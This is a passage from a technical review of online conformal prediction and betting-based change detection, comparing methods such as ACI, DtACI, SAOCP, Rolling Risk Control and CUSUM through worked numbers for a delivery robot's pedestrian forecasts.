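In practice, ACI builds its sets from scores that carry information about the forecasts, rather than using only empty and unlimited sets. Its feedback also tends to spread misses out, because the set after a miss is larger and another miss becomes less likely. Gibbs and Candès model an environment that moves at random among several states, and find that the feedback by itself makes the miss rate settle at least as fast as it would if misses were independent. Misses still cluster in the model because the environment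 can stay for long stretches in a state where the sets are too small.

They use this to bound the probability that the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at least ε. One term of the bound, 2exp(−Tε²/8), would remain even if the environment caused no clustering. For a difference of 10 percentage points over a single crossing, this term is greater than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The term falls to 1% only after about 4,240 steps, or 21 crossings.

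A mathematical test also separates ACI from the trivial methods. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* describes it for the version of the rule that adjusts the radius directly. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for every centimetre by which the error exceeds the radius and 0.1 for every centimetre of unused radius. If the errors are bounded and the step size is well chosen, ACI's total loss is not much greater than that of the best fixed radius chosen in hindsight. A method that switches between empty and unlimited sets fails this test even on simple data. However, the test considers only the total loss over the whole run, which can be low even if losses are high for a stretch.

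Experiments on real data often support the defence, including Gibbs and Candès's tests on share volatility and election results. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran ACI on about 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales. With either of two forecasting models, it covered 89.9% of the outcomes and never missed more than three times in a row. Independent misses at a rate of 10% would produce a run of three in most series of that length, and a run of four in about one series in six, so these results show no sign of clustering. To achieve this, ACI needed infinite sets on at least 5% of the steps with one model and at least 10% with the other.

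*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* reports less reassuring results from a test on ten years of American Express share prices, with a coverage target of 95%. A later version of ACI that tunes its own step size covered 95.6% of days, slightly better than the target, but once missed six days in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of such a run in ten years would be less than one in 10,000. This version also issued infinite sets on at least 10% of days. Another method with a long-run guarantee covered 92% of days and once missed 15 in a row.

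The longest burst of misses comes from the capped version of ACI, which has no guarantee but might well be an engineer's choice for a robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on Amazon's share price, limiting each set to the largest error seen so far. With one of their four forecasting models and one of their two step sizes, it missed 21 trading days in a row, about a month, even though its overall coverage of 89% looked fine.

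The broadest evidence comes from *Improved Online Conformal Prediction*, which tested the self-tuning version of ACI on 120 days of each of 4,227 daily time series. With a standard statistical forecasting model, average coverage was 88.6%. In the 20-day window where each series' miss rate was furthest from the 10% target, the gap averaged 26 percentage points. A miss rate cannot be more than 10 points below 10%, so gaps of this size come from excess misses, about seven in 20 days instead of the expected two. Some of this gap is chance, because the worst of 101 overlapping windows would look bad even if misses were independent, and the paper doesn't report how large the gap would be in that case. The model also forecast 30 days at a time, which delayed ACI's corrections.

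The experiments make it implausible that ACI usually behaves like the nine-to-one sequence, but they do not establish how often a bad stretch occurs in a new setting. Gibbs and Candès note that they tested only two domains. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* explains that a real test of the worst case would need a data sequence built to defeat each algorithm, and that researchers use standard benchmarks instead. Those benchmarks also omit feedback, which matters for a robot. Electricity demand does not change because a prediction set was too small, but a pedestrian may change course when the robot comes too close, which can make the next forecast worse.

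## Online methods that control shorter stretches, and their cost

ACI can meet its target miss rate on average over the long run and still miss many times in a row. How quickly it recovers from a shift depends on a step size that designers must choose without knowing how fast the data will change. Several later methods try to fix these problems while keeping the predictor in use. Some tune the step size automatically, and others change what the feedback counts.

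### Several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, let the data choose the step size. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs several copies of ACI in parallel. In their experiments there were eight, with step sizes that doubled from 0.001 to 0.128. At each step, DtACI does the following:

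1. It issues a prediction set at the weighted average of the copies' working levels.
2. When the outcome arrives, it computes a loss for each copy and lowers the weights of the copies with larger losses.
3. It takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the copies.
4. Each copy makes its own ACI update, according to whether its own set would have covered the outcome.

The third operation keeps the method responsive by preventing a copy that did well for an hour from dominating long after a shift has made its step size unsuitable.

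The loss is the same one that separates ACI from the trivial methods, but applied to levels instead of radii. With α = 0.1, it is the distance between a copy's level and the highest level that would have covered the outcome, multiplied by 0.9 after a miss and by 0.1 otherwise. The expected loss is smallest at the level with a 10% chance of a miss, and ACI's ordinary update is a gradient descent step on this loss.

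*Regret* is a method's total loss minus the total loss of a comparison sequence of levels, which can be chosen in hindsight. Gibbs and Candès bound DtACI's expected regret on every interval of a width that the user selects. They used 500 steps. For an interval of n steps and k copies with suitable tuning, the bound per step is

2 × √((ln(kn) + 2)/n) × (typical loss) + 4(1 + γmax)² × √((V + 1)/n),

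where γmax is the largest step size, V is the total distance that the right level moves during the interval, and the typical loss is a root mean square. Because the bound applies to every such interval, good performance in the first hour cannot make up for poor performance in the second.

But the bound is too loose to be useful for a single crossing. With n = 200, eight copies and a constant right level, it is about 0.38 per step. A crossing in which every disc missed would still satisfy it, because with the level held at 0.1 the loss would be at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per step. The bound falls below 0.09 only once the interval reaches about 3,700 steps, or 18 crossings. The theorem also requires a largest step size slightly above 1, which would roughly triple the bound for one crossing.

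DtACI also gives up part of ACI's original guarantee. With constant tuning parameters, its long-run miss rate can differ slightly from α, although Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in their examples. If the parameters shrink to zero over time, the long-run miss rate equals α again, but the method then gives more weight to old data and reacts more slowly.

Gibbs and Candès ran simulations comparing DtACI with AgACI, which also combines several step sizes but weighs all past data about equally. When a calm series began to make large jumps, AgACI was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it after the series became calm again. DtACI adjusted well to both changes in pace. When the distribution did not shift, DtACI did slightly worse than AgACI.

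### From low regret to coverage

Very low regret does not guarantee few misses, because the loss depends on the size of each shortfall. Under the version of the loss for radii, if every forecast error is 15.1 cm and every disc has a radius of 15 cm, all 200 discs miss, but each miss adds only 0.09 cm to the loss. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, neither a regret bound nor a coverage bound implies the other.

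Gibbs and Candès make the connection with two assumptions about the highest level that would cover the next outcome, given the past. First, its probability density must be at least some p > 0 everywhere between 0 and 1. A level at distance d from the right one then has an expected excess loss of at least pd²/2, so regret can be low only if the level stays close to the right one. Second, a small change in the level must change the probability of coverage only slightly, which rules out bunched errors like those at 15.1 cm.

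Under both assumptions, the regret bound limits the average squared gap between the coverage probability and 90%. In the most favourable case, a regret of 0.38 per step gives a typical gap of at most 87 percentage points. Longer intervals lower this limit, but with a smallest step size of 0.001 it cannot fall below about 10 points. In the simulations, DtACI followed the right level far more closely than these limits guarantee, so the weakness is in the theorem's guarantee.

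### A new copy at every step

DtACI's bound applies to one interval length at a time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction* introduces a *strongly adaptive* method, SAOCP, which bounds regret on intervals of every length at once. SAOCP starts a new copy of a threshold rule at each step, which runs for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides the step number. For example, a copy started at step 8 lasts four times as long as one started at step 6. Some active copies have therefore always started recently enough to have used little data from before a recent shift.

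On any interval of k steps within a run of T steps, the regret is at most 15D√(k(ln T + 1)), where D is the largest possible error. If the robot's errors never exceed a metre, this is about 266 cm per step for a single 200-step crossing. Even a disc of radius zero could lose only 90 cm per step, so the bound rules nothing out until about 2,400 steps. The paper also proves approximate coverage on every interval under assumptions about the distribution, but the coverage error shrinks no faster than k^(−1/4), which is 0.27 for 200 steps before any constants.

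The experiments are more encouraging. The paper compared methods on the 4,227 daily series from the earlier tests of self-tuning ACI, using the 20-day window in each series where a method's miss rate was furthest from 10%. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. Split conformal prediction here uses all past errors. One version of DtACI adjusts levels, and the other adjusts the width of the interval directly.

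| Forecasting model | Split conformal | DtACI, levels | DtACI, widths | SAOCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 47 | 31 | 24 | 21 |
| ARIMA | 29 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Prophet | 61 | 40 | 21 | 17 |

SAOCP did best with all three models, but most of its advantage over the original DtACI came from adjusting widths instead of levels. A coverage gap of 21 points still means about six misses in 20 days instead of two, though some of the excess is due to chance. SAOCP's long-run coverage guarantee is also weaker than ACI's, since the proof is for a randomised variant and the bound depends on how smoothly the weights of the copies change.

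### Steps that shrink

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a step size that starts large and decreases over time. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution, the predictor is fixed, and its errors are continuously distributed. If the step size at time t is proportional to t^(−0.6), the coverage of each individual set converges to 90%, which does not happen when ACI uses a constant step size.

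The long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary data, but it takes effect more slowly. After T steps, the miss rate differs from α by at most (b + η₁)/(η_T × T), where b is the largest possible error and η₁ and η_T are the first and latest step sizes. If the robot's errors never exceed a metre and the first step size is 10 cm, the bound takes about 127,000 steps, or three and a half hours, to fall to ten percentage points. With a constant step size of 10 cm, it takes 110 steps.

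Late shifts are a more serious problem. After ten hours of operation, each miss would enlarge the disc by only about 0.04 mm, and a crossing in which every disc missed would add less than a centimetre. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the designer reset the step size to a larger value whenever the distribution seems to have changed. The long-run average still converges if resets are rare and the steps do not become too small. Their theorem does not include a test for detecting a shift, so the designer has to supply one.

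Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, speed up recovery by correcting old calibration errors. Other online methods keep the errors computed with earlier models. Jun and Ohn's method updates the model after each observation and recomputes every stored error, each time leaving out the point being predicted. This would take too long for an arbitrary model, so they use models such as kernel ridge regression, for which exact formulas replace most of the refitting. In their tests, coverage stayed close to its target and the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. However, the theoretical guarantee, which comes from ACI, applies only to long-run average coverage and does not limit how long recovery takes.

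### Counting misses in a row

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, kept ACI's feedback loop but let the user choose what it counts. Their method, Rolling Risk Control, updates a parameter θ that sets the size of the prediction set:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(loss(t) − r)

Here r is the target for the average loss. The loss can be any bounded quantity, as long as it is always below r for the unlimited set and above r for the empty set. The average loss then approaches r, by the same proof as for ACI.

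One of the losses Feldman and colleagues tested is a *miss counter*, the number of consecutive misses up to the current step. It returns to zero after a covered step. Three separate misses add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the running total, but three in a row add 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If misses were independent with probability 0.1, the counter would average 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so they used 1/9 as their target.

They tested this on five real series covering electricity use, household energy, road traffic, wind power and electricity prices. When the method targeted 90% coverage, the counter averaged more than 1/9, which indicates that misses tended to cluster. When it targeted the counter directly, the average fell to 1/9 and coverage stayed valid. Because each miss adds at least one to the counter, a long-run average of 1/9 also guarantees coverage of at least 88.9%.

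But the guarantee is still an average. Over one crossing, a target of 1/9 corresponds to counter values that sum to about 22, which is enough for one run of six misses. Over fifty crossings the sum is 1,111, enough for one run of 46 misses. Feldman and colleagues point out that the counter has no upper limit, although their theorem requires a bounded loss. They suggest capping it, but left it uncapped in the experiments because its values stayed low.

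For the robot, the update rule limits runs of misses much more tightly than the average does. Suppose θ is the disc's radius, γ = 1 cm, and errors are at most a metre. The first miss in a run adds 8/9 cm to the radius, the second adds 1 8/9 cm, and so on. Starting from 15 cm, 13 straight misses enlarge the disc beyond a metre, after which it cannot miss. The direct threshold rule with the same step size would allow 95 straight misses. If the disc has first shrunk to zero radius during a quiet period, the longest run is 14.

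Alternating misses are much less restricted. If the robot missed at every other step, the radius would only grow from 15 cm to 93 cm by the end of the crossing, so 100 misses are possible.

The method can also control several losses at once. Feldman and colleagues applied it to a system that estimates distances from a car's camera images. When they controlled only the average share of pixels covered, with a target of 80%, coverage at the centre of the image fell below 60% in 17% of frames. When they added a second loss to limit such frames to 10%, their share fell to 9.9% and average pixel coverage rose to about 85.6%. A designer could combine the miss rate and the miss counter in the same way.

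### Why a tighter average makes single steps worse

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, the November 2026 paper showing that a tighter average can harm coverage at single steps, also measures how fast the harm grows. It considers methods that, on any data, keep the observed miss rate within κ/T^β of α after T steps, for every T. Here κ is a constant, and a larger β requires the miss rate to converge to α faster. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1.

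The paper compares each method with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at every step. The method's penalty is the expected number of steps at which exactly one of the two prediction sets contains the outcome. This penalty is at least the expected sum of the gaps between the method's coverage at each step and 90%.

For independent draws from one unknown distribution, the lowest achievable cost grows as √T if β is at most 1/2, and as T^β if β is larger. Every method incurs the √T growth because it has to learn the distribution, so enforcing the average raises the growth rate only when β exceeds 1/2.

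Above that point, the permitted deviation, κT^(1−β), grows more slowly than the chance variation in an ideal predictor's miss count. The method then has to intervene repeatedly to keep the count within the permitted band, on a share of steps inversely proportional to the band's width. Over T steps, it intervenes about T/T^(1−β) = T^β times.

Suppose the robot starts with ideal discs but must always keep its miss count within 21 of the target. Even on a street where nothing changes, it would have to replace about one disc in 93 with an unlimited disc and one in 840 with an empty disc. The empty discs, about one every four crossings, would serve only to keep the miss count from falling too far below the target.

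ACI with shrinking steps pays more than the minimum, because its threshold keeps moving around the right value.

| Long-run gap shrinks at least as fast as | Lowest possible cost | Cost of ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| T^(−0.3) | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| T^(−0.5) | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| T^(−0.7) | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

In 500 simulations of 250,000 steps each, ACI's cost grew at about these rates, while the cost of truncated split conformal prediction, which intervenes only at the edge of its permitted range, grew at the lowest possible rate.

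The theorem concerns the drawback on stable data. If a robot is likely to face frequent shifts, faster correction may be worth some instability between them. The paper leaves open how to keep good coverage at single steps during a shift while also enforcing the average coverage.

### The price of a hard quota

Liu, also writing in November 2026, calculates what is lost by obeying the hard quota, under which misses may never exceed α times the number of steps so far. In one example, a model in a factory lists the possible faults in each part. An inspector must correct every omission immediately, from a budget that starts at zero and gains one unit before every tenth part. The first nine lists must therefore include every possible fault.

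Even an ideal predictor needs larger sets to meet this quota. If each disc misses independently with probability 0.1, there is a 61% chance of at least one miss in the first nine steps, which already breaks it. Liu measures the price as the total extra set size compared with the best predictor that has a 10% miss rate and no quota. The price depends on when one adds up the cost:

| When the cost is judged | Growth of the minimum price | Value at T = 10,000, before constants |
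|---|---|---|
| At a final step fixed in advance | log T | 9 |
| At the fixed step with the highest expected cost | T^(1/3) | 22 |
| At the worst moment of each run, chosen afterwards | √T | 100 |

When the final step is known, the method can plan to use its entire quota of misses by then, so smaller sets late in the run offset most of the cost of larger ones earlier. If the expected cost must stay low at every step, the method needs a permanent reserve of unused misses. A reserve of size L adds a cost proportional to L, because unused misses mean that earlier sets were larger than necessary. Keeping the miss count within a band of width L adds a cost proportional to T/L². The two costs balance when L is about T^(1/3). If each run is judged at its own worst step, the cost also includes random swings in set size, which grow as √T.

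These rates require independent draws from one distribution, a finite size even for the unlimited set, and a smooth trade-off between set size and miss probability. Liu's methods keep to the quota on any data, including during a shift, but they may then need larger sets.

The simplest way to enforce the quota is to add a guard to ACI that issues the unlimited set whenever another miss would exceed the quota. Liu tested this on California house prices with two forecasting models. Without the guard, ACI exceeded the quota in every run, by as many as 12 misses. The guard prevented every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one model and 4.1% longer with the other. A rule that Liu designed to maintain a reserve produced intervals 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than those of guarded ACI. Liu shuffled the houses into random order, so these modest increases in length apply to data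 without a shift.

### How many misses each method allows in one crossing

The table gives the worst case for a 200-step crossing when each method restarts its count or threshold at the kerb. For the methods that adjust the radius directly, the disc starts at 15 cm and no error exceeds a metre.

| Method | Most misses | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| ACI, γ = 0.005 | 40 | 40 |
| DtACI | no useful limit | no useful limit |
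| SAOCP | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Shrinking steps, starting at 10 cm | about 165 | about 165 |
| Rolling Risk Control on the miss counter, γ = 1 cm | 103 | 14 |
| Truncated split conformal, count within 0.5√t of target | 27 | 15 |
| Hard quota | 20 | 20 |

The hard quota has the lowest total, but all 20 misses can still occur in the last two seconds of the crossing. Truncated split conformal prediction allows a few more misses but needs only two unlimited discs at the start instead of nine. But it also issues an empty disc after 25 steps without a miss. A designer would probably remove the lower limit on misses that causes this, which would raise the longest possible run from 15 to 27.

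These figures hold only if the method restarts at each crossing. A robot that carries the hard quota over from one crossing to the next can miss throughout an entire crossing, as in the nine-to-one sequence. A robot with shrinking steps can do the same after ten hours of operation.

A guard like Liu's can enforce almost any limit on misses, including one over a rolling window, such as at most two misses in any 20 steps. It issues an unlimited disc whenever another miss would break the limit, but an unlimited disc leaves the robot no safe path to plan. If the robot's camera failed and every finite disc missed, the hard quota would make at least nine in ten discs unlimited, and the robot could do little except stop.

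## How a change detector works and what its alarm guarantees

A hard quota stops the robot once it has used up its allowed misses. A change detector instead stops it when the record of hits and misses is too inconsistent with the 10% miss rate expected from calibration. Many recent detectors measure this inconsistency with an imaginary bet.

### A bet on misses

A gambler starts with one unit of money and suspects that the delivery robot's miss rate has jumped from 10% to 50%. At each step the gambler bets on a miss, at odds that would be fair if the rate were still 10%. A miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a covered step multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. If the rate is 50%, the wealth soon grows very large.

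Statisticians call this running wealth a *test martingale*. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c if there has been no change. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching c. The bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. The cases where the gambler quits with at least c contribute at least c times their probability to that expectation, so their probability cannot exceed 1/c.

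If the detector raises its alarm when its wealth reaches 1,000, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 0.1%, whether the robot runs for one crossing or for a year. This guarantee holds as long as the chance of a miss at the next step, given the past, is never above 10%, even if the data are not exchangeable.

An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if it is repeated at every step. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations. A standard lower confidence limit, set to exceed the true mean 10% of the time, did so at about that rate when checked once. When they recomputed it after every observation, the share of streams in which it had exceeded the true mean at least once soon passed 10%. For a limit based on betting, the error rate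 stayed within 10% in both cases.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, point out that Rolling Risk Control, which generalises ACI, accumulates evidence of excess misses much as the gambler's wealth does. It adds the evidence up instead of multiplying it, and uses the total to resize the next set instead of stopping at a threshold.

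### Restarting the bet

A gambler who keeps betting on a change loses nearly all their wealth if no change comes. At a 10% miss rate, the bet above typically loses about 31% of the wealth per step. If the miss rate jumps to 50% halfway through a crossing, after 100 steps at 10%, the gambler needs about 72 more steps just to get back to the starting wealth of one unit.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a detector from the 1950s, avoids this problem. In betting terms, it tops the wealth back up to one unit whenever it falls below that, so earlier losses don't delay the detection of a later change. But the top-ups are new money, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to the total, and a false alarm is certain to occur eventually if the detector runs forever without a change.

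CUSUM controls the *average run length*, the expected number of steps before a false alarm. An alarm threshold of c guarantees an average run length of at least c steps. For the robot, a threshold of 1,000 means an average of at least 100 seconds, or five crossings, between needless halts. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that designers accept an occasional false alarm because fast detection requires it. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) notes that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length. That result assumes the designer knows the distributions before and after the change.

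Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a detector can raise false alarms early quite often and still have a long average run, if its other runs are long enough. CUSUM also limits the chance of a false alarm over a short period. It raises an alarm only if a bet started at one of the steps reaches the threshold c, and by Ville's inequality each bet has at most a 1/c chance of doing so when nothing has changed. Over 200 steps with a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 200/1,000, or 20%.

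That bound is fairly tight for a detector whose average run is only 1,000 steps. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for high thresholds, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential, which would make the chance of one 18%. To lower the bound to 1% per crossing, the designer would have to raise the threshold to 20,000. This adds about six steps to the time it takes to detect a jump to 50%.

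### How long the alarm takes

If the wealth is one unit when the change comes and the gambler has guessed the new miss rate correctly, the average delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of log-wealth per step. The formula uses logarithms because they turn the multiplications of wealth into sums.

After the miss rate jumps to 50%, log-wealth grows by 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.556 = 0.511 per step. The alarm threshold is ln 1,000 = 6.91, so the alarm takes about 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds, and the robot misses about seven times in that period.

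A rise to 15% is much harder to detect. The matching bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 after a miss and by 0.944 after a covered step, so log-wealth grows by only 0.0122 per step on average. The alarm then takes about 565 steps, or nearly three crossings. The robot would need 40 misses, twice the target number, to trigger an alarm on the last step of a single crossing. If misses are independent, only about one crossing in 25 would produce an alarm.

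ACI responds to the same two shifts by lowering its working level. In the worst case, larger finite discs do not reduce the miss rate, because the excess errors are larger than any in the calibration data. If the miss rate jumps to 50% in this case, the level falls by an average of 0.005 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.002 per step. It reaches zero after about 50 steps and 25 misses, and ACI then starts to produce infinite discs.

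| | Jump to 50% | Rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: steps until the alarm | 14 | 565 |
| Detector: misses by then | 7 | 85 |
| Detector: misses above the target rate | 6 | 28 |
| ACI: steps until the level reaches zero | 50 | 400 |
| ACI: misses by then | 25 | 60 |
| ACI: misses above the target rate | 20 | 20 |

ACI allows 20 excess misses before the level reaches zero, whatever the size of the shift. The detector needs very few excess misses to raise an alarm when the shift is large, but many when the shift is small enough to be mistaken for chance. The two counts are equal when the new miss rate is about 17%.

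If larger discs help, ACI reduces the misses early and the robot keeps moving. If they do not, about four in five discs are infinite from then on, so the robot stops slowly and erratically. The detector stops the robot once and does not help it before then.

### Changes of unknown size at unknown times

The delays calculated above assume that the gambler bets on the true rate. A gambler who bets on 50% when the true rate is 15% loses money on average and will probably never raise the alarm. Splitting the first unit equally between bets on 50% and 15% solves this. Either half must then grow 2,000-fold to raise the alarm by itself, which lengthens the delay from 14 steps to 15 when the true rate is 50%, and from 565 steps to about 621 when it is 15%.

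Designers can treat the unknown time of the change in the same way, by dividing the original unit of wealth among gamblers who start at different steps instead of adding new money. The total stake remains one unit, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the robot shares the unit equally among the 200 steps of a crossing, the gambler who starts just after the change must grow a stake of 1/200 to 1,000. After a jump to 50%, this takes about 24 steps instead of CUSUM's 14, but the bound on the probability of a false alarm falls from 20% to 0.1% per crossing.

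Bhattacharyya and Ramdas combine both kinds of splitting in a detector that bets on ranks instead of misses. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Under exchangeability, and with random tie-breaking, each rank is independent of the earlier ones, which keeps the bets fair. The detector can react when errors grow larger, even before they cause misses.

The standard method of this kind, developed by Vladimir Vovk, uses a single gambler who starts at the first step. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which this method's detection delay grows in proportion to the time before the change. Their own detector's delay grows only with the logarithm of that time, and they prove that, to a first approximation, no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can have a shorter delay. In simulations on normally distributed data whose mean jumped by 1.2 standard deviations, a simplified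 version of their detector caught late changes up to about 350 times faster than Vovk's method.

If each score is ranked against all earlier ones, the scores that follow a change join the comparison group, and later ones begin to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) therefore compares each score with a fixed reference sample. The gambler pays a small tax on each bet to allow for the chance that this sample is unrepresentative. The initial unit is divided among the possible starts, and later starts get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough that late starts still have a useful stake.

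With those shares and the robot's bet, a jump to 50% would take about 44 steps to detect if it came after an hour of continuous operation, and about 49 if it came after ten hours. A single gambler who had been betting for the whole first hour would need more than 40 minutes to detect the jump. Liu and colleagues prove that any detector that bounds its chance of ever raising a false alarm must respond more slowly to later changes, even if it knows both distributions.

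In their simulations, an earlier detector with a fixed reference sample had a median delay of 24 steps when the change came immediately and 216 steps when it came after 4,000 ordinary steps. The new detector was two to four times faster for late changes. They also tested a photo classifier on 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones, with 1,000 reference images. The median delay was 51 images for the new detector and 245 for the earlier one.

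Restarts cannot make up for a missing baseline. If the distribution changes very early, almost all the data come from the new distribution, and the stream looks like one that never changed. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, when both distributions are unknown, no detector with a bounded false-alarm probability is guaranteed to catch every change that occurs at a fixed early time. A reference sample from before deployment avoids this problem. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), reference sets of only 30 examples were enough in practice to control the average run length, although the proof applies only as the set grows.

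### Testing for harm instead of change

A detector that looks for any change in distribution may halt the robot because pedestrians have begun to walk more predictably and its forecasts have improved. A one-sided bet on misses avoids this problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas generalize the idea into a test for harmful shifts. The user chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a covered step, and the largest acceptable increase in average loss.

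The test then works in three steps:

1. It computes an upper confidence limit on the average loss under calibration conditions.
2. After each new outcome, it updates a lower confidence limit on the average loss since deployment, using a method that stays valid under constant checking.
3. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the acceptable increase.

If the average loss never rises by more than the acceptable amount, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level δ that the user picks. This guarantee holds however the data drift, as long as the observations are independent.

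Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points of extra error. They fed it clean images and several kinds of corrupted ones, 50 times each. Only shifting and distorting the digit's position did consistent harm, although this is arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored the miss rate of prediction sets with a 10% target and a tolerance of five points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerance. A detector that responds to any change could have stopped the system in the milder fog too.

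When a robot has been running for a long time, its average miss rate since deployment responds slowly to change. After an hour at a 10% miss rate, a jump to 50% takes more than eight minutes to push the overall rate above 15%, even without any statistical margin. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and accept a bound on the average run length instead of the chance of any false alarm.

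Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk at any step so far, given the past, has exceeded its limit. They bet on losses much as the gambler bets on misses, and adjust the stakes to the losses seen so far. The test does not require independent observations. In one experiment, they gradually replaced photographs of everyday objects with house numbers, which the classifier was supposed to flag as outliers. A simple running average of the errors followed the true risk closely but raised many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and had the shortest delays of the methods that did. Results were similar for satellite images taken over several years and for a ship's turbine as it wore out.

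All these tests for harm need observed outcomes, so late outcomes delay the alarm and hidden ones provide no evidence. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer true outcomes. A second model predicts the missing ones, and a small number of true outcomes at each round corrects its bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, though it then does little to speed up detection. Zhang and colleagues note that methods that use no true outcomes depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

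### When the baseline is wrong

A bound on false alarms depends on an accurate description of normal conditions. Suppose an unlucky calibration draw leaves the robot with a true miss rate of 11% instead of 10%. Bets at the 10% odds then become slightly profitable, and for the gambler who bets on 15%, the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm rises from 0.1% to about 2%. To guard against this, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an upper limit for the calibration loss, and Liu and colleagues tax each bet.

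Dependence between neighbouring steps can cause more false alarms. A pedestrian who is hard to predict at one moment is usually still hard to predict a tenth of a second later. If the robot's misses came only in runs of five, with one run every 50 steps, the average miss rate would be exactly 10%. But CUSUM would raise an alarm at every run, because five straight misses multiply the wealth by at least 3,125. The robot would brake every five seconds even though nothing had changed.

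*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a similar failure on two real data streams. Thresholds set on shuffled data for a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates of 68% to 99% when the data arrived in their natural order. The excess came partly from dependence between observations and partly from real drift that the test was not meant to flag. Setting the thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find the changes of interest.

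Small trials cannot confirm that a detector stays within its false-alarm limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a betting detector on 120 streams with a shift and 40 without. The detector caught every shift and raised no false alarms on the streams without one. According to the paper, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.8%, so it does not confirm the intended 5%.

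### Silence and late alarms

Ville's inequality limits the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. It does not give the probability that the system is safe when there has been no alarm, and Timans and colleagues state that their high-probability assurances do not apply when the risk has risen. The absence of an alarm during one crossing is weak evidence of safety, since about 24 in 25 crossings with a 15% miss rate would end without one.

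Some limits follow from the arithmetic of the bet and hold for any data. With the bet on 50% and a threshold of 1,000, CUSUM always raises an alarm by the fifth miss in a row. None of the online methods can guarantee a run that short. But each covered step reduces the wealth, so the robot can miss many more times without an alarm if the misses are spread out. A single crossing can contain 56 misses without an alarm, compared with at most 40 misses under ACI.

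The alarm comes only after the misses that trigger it. It takes an average of 14 steps after a jump to 50%, but the delay varies widely. If misses are independent, the chance of an alarm is 38% within one second, 80% within two and 95% within three. If the pedestrian is 1.5 metres away and the robot needs a second to brake, it may avoid a collision when the alarm takes one second but not when it takes three.

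Engineers who work on safety-critical systems have therefore replaced the average delay with a deadline. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on satellite navigation, treats any alarm after the maximum permitted delay as a missed detection. It limits the probability of a false alarm within a fixed-length interval, instead of the average time between false alarms. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) likewise argues that the measure safety-critical systems need is the probability of detection within a required time. With a deadline of two seconds, the robot's detector would miss one in five jumps to 50%.

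*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) studies detectors designed for such a deadline, including their worst case over all possible times of change. But the probability of detecting a shift by the deadline depends on the size of the shift. For the robot, it is 80% if the miss rate jumps to 50% and close to zero if it rises to 15%. A designer therefore can't give a single probability without knowing which shifts to expect.

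## What a safety case must claim about one episode

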